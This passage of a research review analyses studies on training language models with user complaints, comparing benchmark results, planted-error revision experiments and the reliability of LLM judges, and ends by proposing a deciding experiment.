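| | Mistral-7B, WildChat | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The first two columns of scores show whether complaints help find useful prompts. On MT-Bench, complaint prompts did better than random ones in two of four settings, both with Vicuna-7B, and worse in the two with Mistral-7B. The paper's text gives the number as three, perhaps because complaint-based answers beat random prompts in three of the four. On WildBench, complaint prompts never did better than random ones.

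The last two columns show the effect of adding the content of the complaints. It raised three of the four MT-Bench scores and left the other almost unchanged, but it lowered all four WildBench scores by between 4 and 20 points. Vicuna-7B ended up below its untrained score of 26.0 both times. By contrast, the earlier KTO runs, which used only polarity, had left Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench scores almost unchanged.

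Liu and colleagues report that all eight MT-Bench differences from the random prompts are statistically significant. Three of these differences, all for Mistral-7B, are losses, yet they take the significance as confirmation that targeted fixes help on MT-Bench. On WildBench, the losses from complaint-based answers are significant in all four settings.

They also rescored the Vicuna-7B models trained on WildChat prompts, using WildBench's judging instructions instead of MT-Bench's. The complaint-based model again came last, with 0.1 points, against 4.6 for the model trained on random prompts and 4.8 for the one trained on complaint prompts answered from scratch.

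### Why the complaint-based answers did worse on WildBench

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that targeted fixes help with easy tasks but not hard ones. WildBench's prompts average 499 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, and GPT-4o-mini rated them more complex (4.31 against 3.85 out of 5). The other is that WildBench's requests are clearer and more fully specified, and a model trained to infer users' unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

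The second explanation is more convincing because it gives a mechanism. The complaints aren't in the training data, so the model learns to add things nobody asked for, such as a deadline. These additions may suit a short, vague request, but can spoil a long one that already lists what the user wants.

The reward-model results suggest a third possibility. With the complaint hidden, FsfairX rated most of the complaint-based answers below the ones written from scratch. Training also hides the complaint, so if many of the answers were replies to a complaint, the model learned to answer requests with fragments. WildChat had the lowest win rate, 9%, and also produced Mistral-7B's largest loss. But this possibility doesn't explain the gains on MT-Bench.

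Wrongly detected complaints may have added to the damage. In 97 of Kongsilp's simulations, each covering two weeks of online shopping tasks, the small model tended to do worse at the end when more of its training examples were failed attempts (a rank correlation of −0.81). Those examples were used in a different kind of training, but the result shows that having a lot of data doesn't necessarily make up for errors in it.

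### Planted errors

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted cases in which they knew exactly what was wrong with an answer, so they made their own:

1. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to the 500 hard prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0.
2. Gemini 3 Flash planted an error in each answer in four different ways, giving 2,000 flawed answers. It swapped a cause with its effect, deleted an essential detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. It also wrote a short complaint in the style of a hurried user, such as "You forgot to import json."
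3. A model revised each flawed answer twice, once with the complaint (the guided revision) and once without it (the unguided revision). The large reviser was Gemini 3 Flash and the small one Qwen3-8B.
4. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the complaint and decided whether each revision had fixed the problem.
5. Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

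Annotators judged 92% of a sample of 64 supposedly flawed answers to be wrong. The main results exclude creative writing because the method worked less well there, with only 59% of 32 such answers judged wrong.

The researchers repeated the last three steps with 1,000 real complaints from English conversations in ShareLM. Both revisions started from the old answer, so the complaint was the only difference between them. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of the complaint's content better than the one in 2025.

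| Reviser and data | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Large, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

(For the small model and planted errors, the paper's text gives the figures above, while its results table has 49% and 81%.)

Complaints helped in every case, and helped the small model more. The large model could already find most of the planted errors when asked to improve the answer.

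A further test used weaker complaints on 100 prompts for each type of error. A bare "Wrong" raised the fix rate by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. Naming the problem without the solution raised it by about 6 and 17 points, and giving the solution raised it by about 9 and 32. Being told only that the answer was wrong therefore provided about a third of the benefit, and the content of the complaint provided the rest. A bare rejection can also mislead a model. The large model's fix rate for answers that reversed cause and effect fell from 85% to 80% when it was told only that the answer was wrong, although a difference that small could be chance.

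### Which revision the judge preferred

The next table shows Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices between the two revisions. The last column covers only the cases where the guided revision fixed the problem and the unguided one didn't.

| Reviser and data | Chose guided | Chose unguided | Tie | Chose guided when only it had fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, planted errors | 27% | 38% | 35% | 55% of 205 |
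| Small, planted errors | 51% | 34% | 15% | 81% of 574 |
| Large, real complaints | 33% | 55% | 12% | 34% of 215 |
| Small, real complaints | 35% | 52% | 13% | 54% of 274 |

(The 574 cases are too few for a fix rate that rose by 32 points over 2,000 answers, which requires at least 632. Some of the small model's answers are presumably missing from the comparison.)

In three of the four settings, the judge chose the unguided revisions more often, even though they fixed fewer problems. When both revisions fix the error, the judge may be right to prefer the unguided one for its other improvements. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore rely on the last column, where they count any choice except the guided revision as an error.

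For planted errors, this is strong evidence of a flaw in the judge. When the judge compared the original answers with flawed copies that were otherwise almost identical, it chose the original at least 96% of the time for every type of error. Even if all its mistakes had been among the 205 hard cases, it would still have judged at least three quarters of those cases correctly. After a model had revised the answers, the judge was right in only 55% of them. The other changes in the text evidently made the judge less accurate.

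Those changes seem to have been largely stylistic. According to a model that classified the revisions, the guided ones had more changes of substance and the unguided ones had more changes of style. To try to make both sides equally polished, the researchers took unguided revisions that still contained the error and had the model revise them again, both with and without the complaint. In 123 cases, only the second revision with the complaint fixed the error, and the judge chose it in just 34% of them.

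### Whether judges miss what they can't fix

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model is worst at judging the problems it can't solve. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the small model, in which only the guided revision was right. It chose correctly in 88% of cases where it had been able to fix the error without help, and in 72% of cases where it had needed the complaint. Qwen3-8B also judged its own revisions less accurately than Gemini 3.1 Pro did (68% against 81%).

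A simpler explanation is that some errors are hard for any model to detect, whether it is revising its own answer or judging another model's. Under either explanation, judges are least reliable in the cases where a complaint helps most.

The paper's title, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, still overstates the finding. A judge much stronger than the reviser usually detected the benefit. In a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the reviser, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 95% of the cases that only the guided revision had fixed.

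This affects how much of the 2025 results a poor judge can explain. FsfairX is a small reward model that was rating answers by GPT-4o-mini, so it could well have missed real corrections. The training results are harder to explain this way, because GPT-4 is far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter models whose answers it scored and should have detected most of their mistakes. It also used the same instructions on both benchmarks, yet gave most of the models trained on complaint-based answers higher scores on MT-Bench and lower scores on WildBench. A judge that just couldn't detect the benefit of complaints wouldn't produce that pattern, let alone a 20-point loss.

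### Why the real complaints are a weaker test

When an error is planted, the complaint is true by design, so a revision that does what the complaint asks also corrects the answer. A real user may be wrong or may have changed their mind. If the tenant changed the deadline to Monday, an email that still said Friday would count as not fixed, even if it was a reasonable answer to her request.

On real data, "fixed" therefore means that the revision addressed the complaint. Only the guided reviser had read the complaint, so the measure favors the guided revision. The rise from 70% to 89% shows that a model can follow a complaint, but not how much the answers improved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only an approximation for real complaints.

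The kappa between people and the model on whether a revision had fixed the problem was also 0.81 for 94 planted errors but only 0.24 for 63 real complaints. Kappa can be low despite fairly high agreement if nearly all the labels are the same, and the paper doesn't give the raw agreement. Even so, the model's judgments determine which cases enter the last column of the table, so many of the 215 cases may not belong there.

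The judge's choices give some reason for suspicion. With the large reviser, the judge chose the guided revision in 34% of the 215 cases where it was supposedly the only successful one. The published totals imply that it did so in about 32% of the other 785. These rates are almost the same, so either the judge couldn't see the fixes at all or the labels didn't identify real fixes. For planted errors, the same calculation gives 55% against 24%, so the labels were clearly informative there. They were also informative for the small reviser with real complaints (54% against 28%).

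The judge was also at a disadvantage because it wasn't shown the complaint. It could detect a wrong fact without the complaint, but not that the tenant wanted a deadline. In the 2025 experiment, showing FsfairX the complaint raised the share of complaint-based answers it preferred from 19% to 48% in one case and from 9% to 44% in another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't report a test in which the judge was shown the complaint, although Shi and colleagues had already given their judge a checklist of what the user wanted.

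Human comparisons of the revisions could have settled who was right, but the researchers found them too difficult because the answers were long, the differences were small and the subjects were specialised. Even when checking single revisions, the annotators couldn't guarantee that the model had introduced no new mistakes. The researchers also didn't train a model on the revisions, though they write that they expect their findings to hold for training.

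### General and personal complaints

The two studies also used different complaints. Liu and colleagues trained on the complaints their detector found, and left to future work the question of whose preferences a model should follow. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only the 47.9% of detected complaints that passed their filter for personal taste.

That filter counts a complaint as general if it points out a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or crucial missing information, and as personal if it concerns taste, such as "Make it shorter", or one user's circumstances. The tenant's complaint about the boiler is clearly general. The complaint about the missing deadline is harder to classify, because it is general only if a deadline is crucial in an email to a landlord.

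The remaining 52.1% aren't all personal complaints, because the filter also removes messages that aren't complaints, such as new questions that the detector flagged by mistake. The result also depends on the definition. Li and colleagues used a stricter test, under which every correct answer must meet the user's point, and only 19.4% of points passed.

Personal complaints, like the one about vegan pasta, can improve one answer and still be bad training data. Up to half of the complaint-based answers in the 2025 training sets may have had this problem, which fits the losses on WildBench. Nobody has repeated that training with the filter, so it isn't clear how much of those losses the filter would prevent.

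The filter also allows a rough estimate of how many complaints contain information a modern model needs to fix the problem. In 21.5% of the cases that passed the filter, the large reviser addressed the complaint only in its guided revision. Since 47.9% of detected complaints passed, this is about 10% of all detected complaints. For the small reviser, it is about 13%. These estimates are uncertain because they rely on the "fixed" labels, but they suggest that most detected complaints are either unsuitable for general training or about problems that a current model can fix without the complaint.

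### Evidence from other experiments

The earlier *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) made a similar comparison, using human evaluators and feedback written on request. The evaluators preferred a model's revised summary to its first attempt 59.4% of the time when the model had no feedback, and 63.9% of the time when it did. Measured from an even 50% split, asking for a revision without feedback produced about two thirds of the improvement. Because the evaluators were human, a blind spot in an automated judge can't explain why the feedback added so little.

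The closest test of training on complaints from a public log is still the one by Jin and colleagues. Guided rewrites clearly beat rewrites from scratch when the judge saw the user's persona, but by only about a point or less on standard benchmarks, where it didn't. Judges may need to know the user to recognise the benefit, or the complaints may have been mostly personal and taught little of use to anyone else. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 7.5 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after correcting for length, so the judge on that test was apparently rewarding longer answers.

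*ThoughtTrace* suggests that users' messages leave out much of what they think. Its 1,058 participants chatted with a model and privately noted their reactions to its answers. GPT-5.4 rewrote the answers they had disliked, guided by either the user's next message or the private note. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the resulting pairs with DPO. Qwen's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 24.6% to 44.0% when the messages guided the rewrites, and to 47.9% when the notes did.

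The gap between messages and notes is partly due to the amount of data, because the notes identified more disliked answers and so produced 1,000 pairs, compared with 450 from the messages. The experiment also had no version with answers rewritten from scratch, so much of the gain in both cases may come from imitating GPT-5.4.

The notes are more informative. A language model rated how well users' next messages covered their reactions, and the average score was 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. That score is low partly because most reactions were positive, and satisfied users often don't mention it. When three leading models guessed the reactions from the conversation, including the next message if there was one, their guesses scored 2.5. This supports the idea that users know things a model can't work out, but it also shows that a complaint contains only some of them.

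### The experiment that would decide

Liu and colleagues showed that unfiltered complaints, added through a simple prompt, can produce worse training data than a strong model's fresh answers, especially for long and detailed requests. The complaints may still contain useful information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that an accurate complaint helps a model correct an error, and that a judge comparing two revised answers can overlook the correction. They didn't establish how often this happens with real complaints or whether training on the corrections improves a model.

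To decide between them, researchers would have to train models on the revisions and measure the results without relying on a judge's taste. They could start with general complaints about code, where running the program shows whether an answer works. One model would write four new answers to each request:

- one from scratch
- one that revises the old answer without the complaint
- one that revises it with the real complaint
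- one that revises it with a complaint from a different conversation

The researchers would then train four copies of the same model, one on each set, and test them on new programming requests. The second set would show how much of any improvement comes from seeing the old answer, and the fourth would show how much comes from having any complaint in the prompt. An LLM judge would compare the same answers without seeing the test results.

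If the copy trained with real complaints wrote more working programs and the judge didn't prefer its answers, Don-Yehiya and colleagues would be right on both points. If it wrote no more working programs than the other three copies, complaints would be useful for repairing the answers they refer to, but not for training on code. Other requests would need a human test. Ideally, the people who made the requests would choose between answers without knowing which model wrote which, since they, unlike outside annotators, would know what they had wanted.
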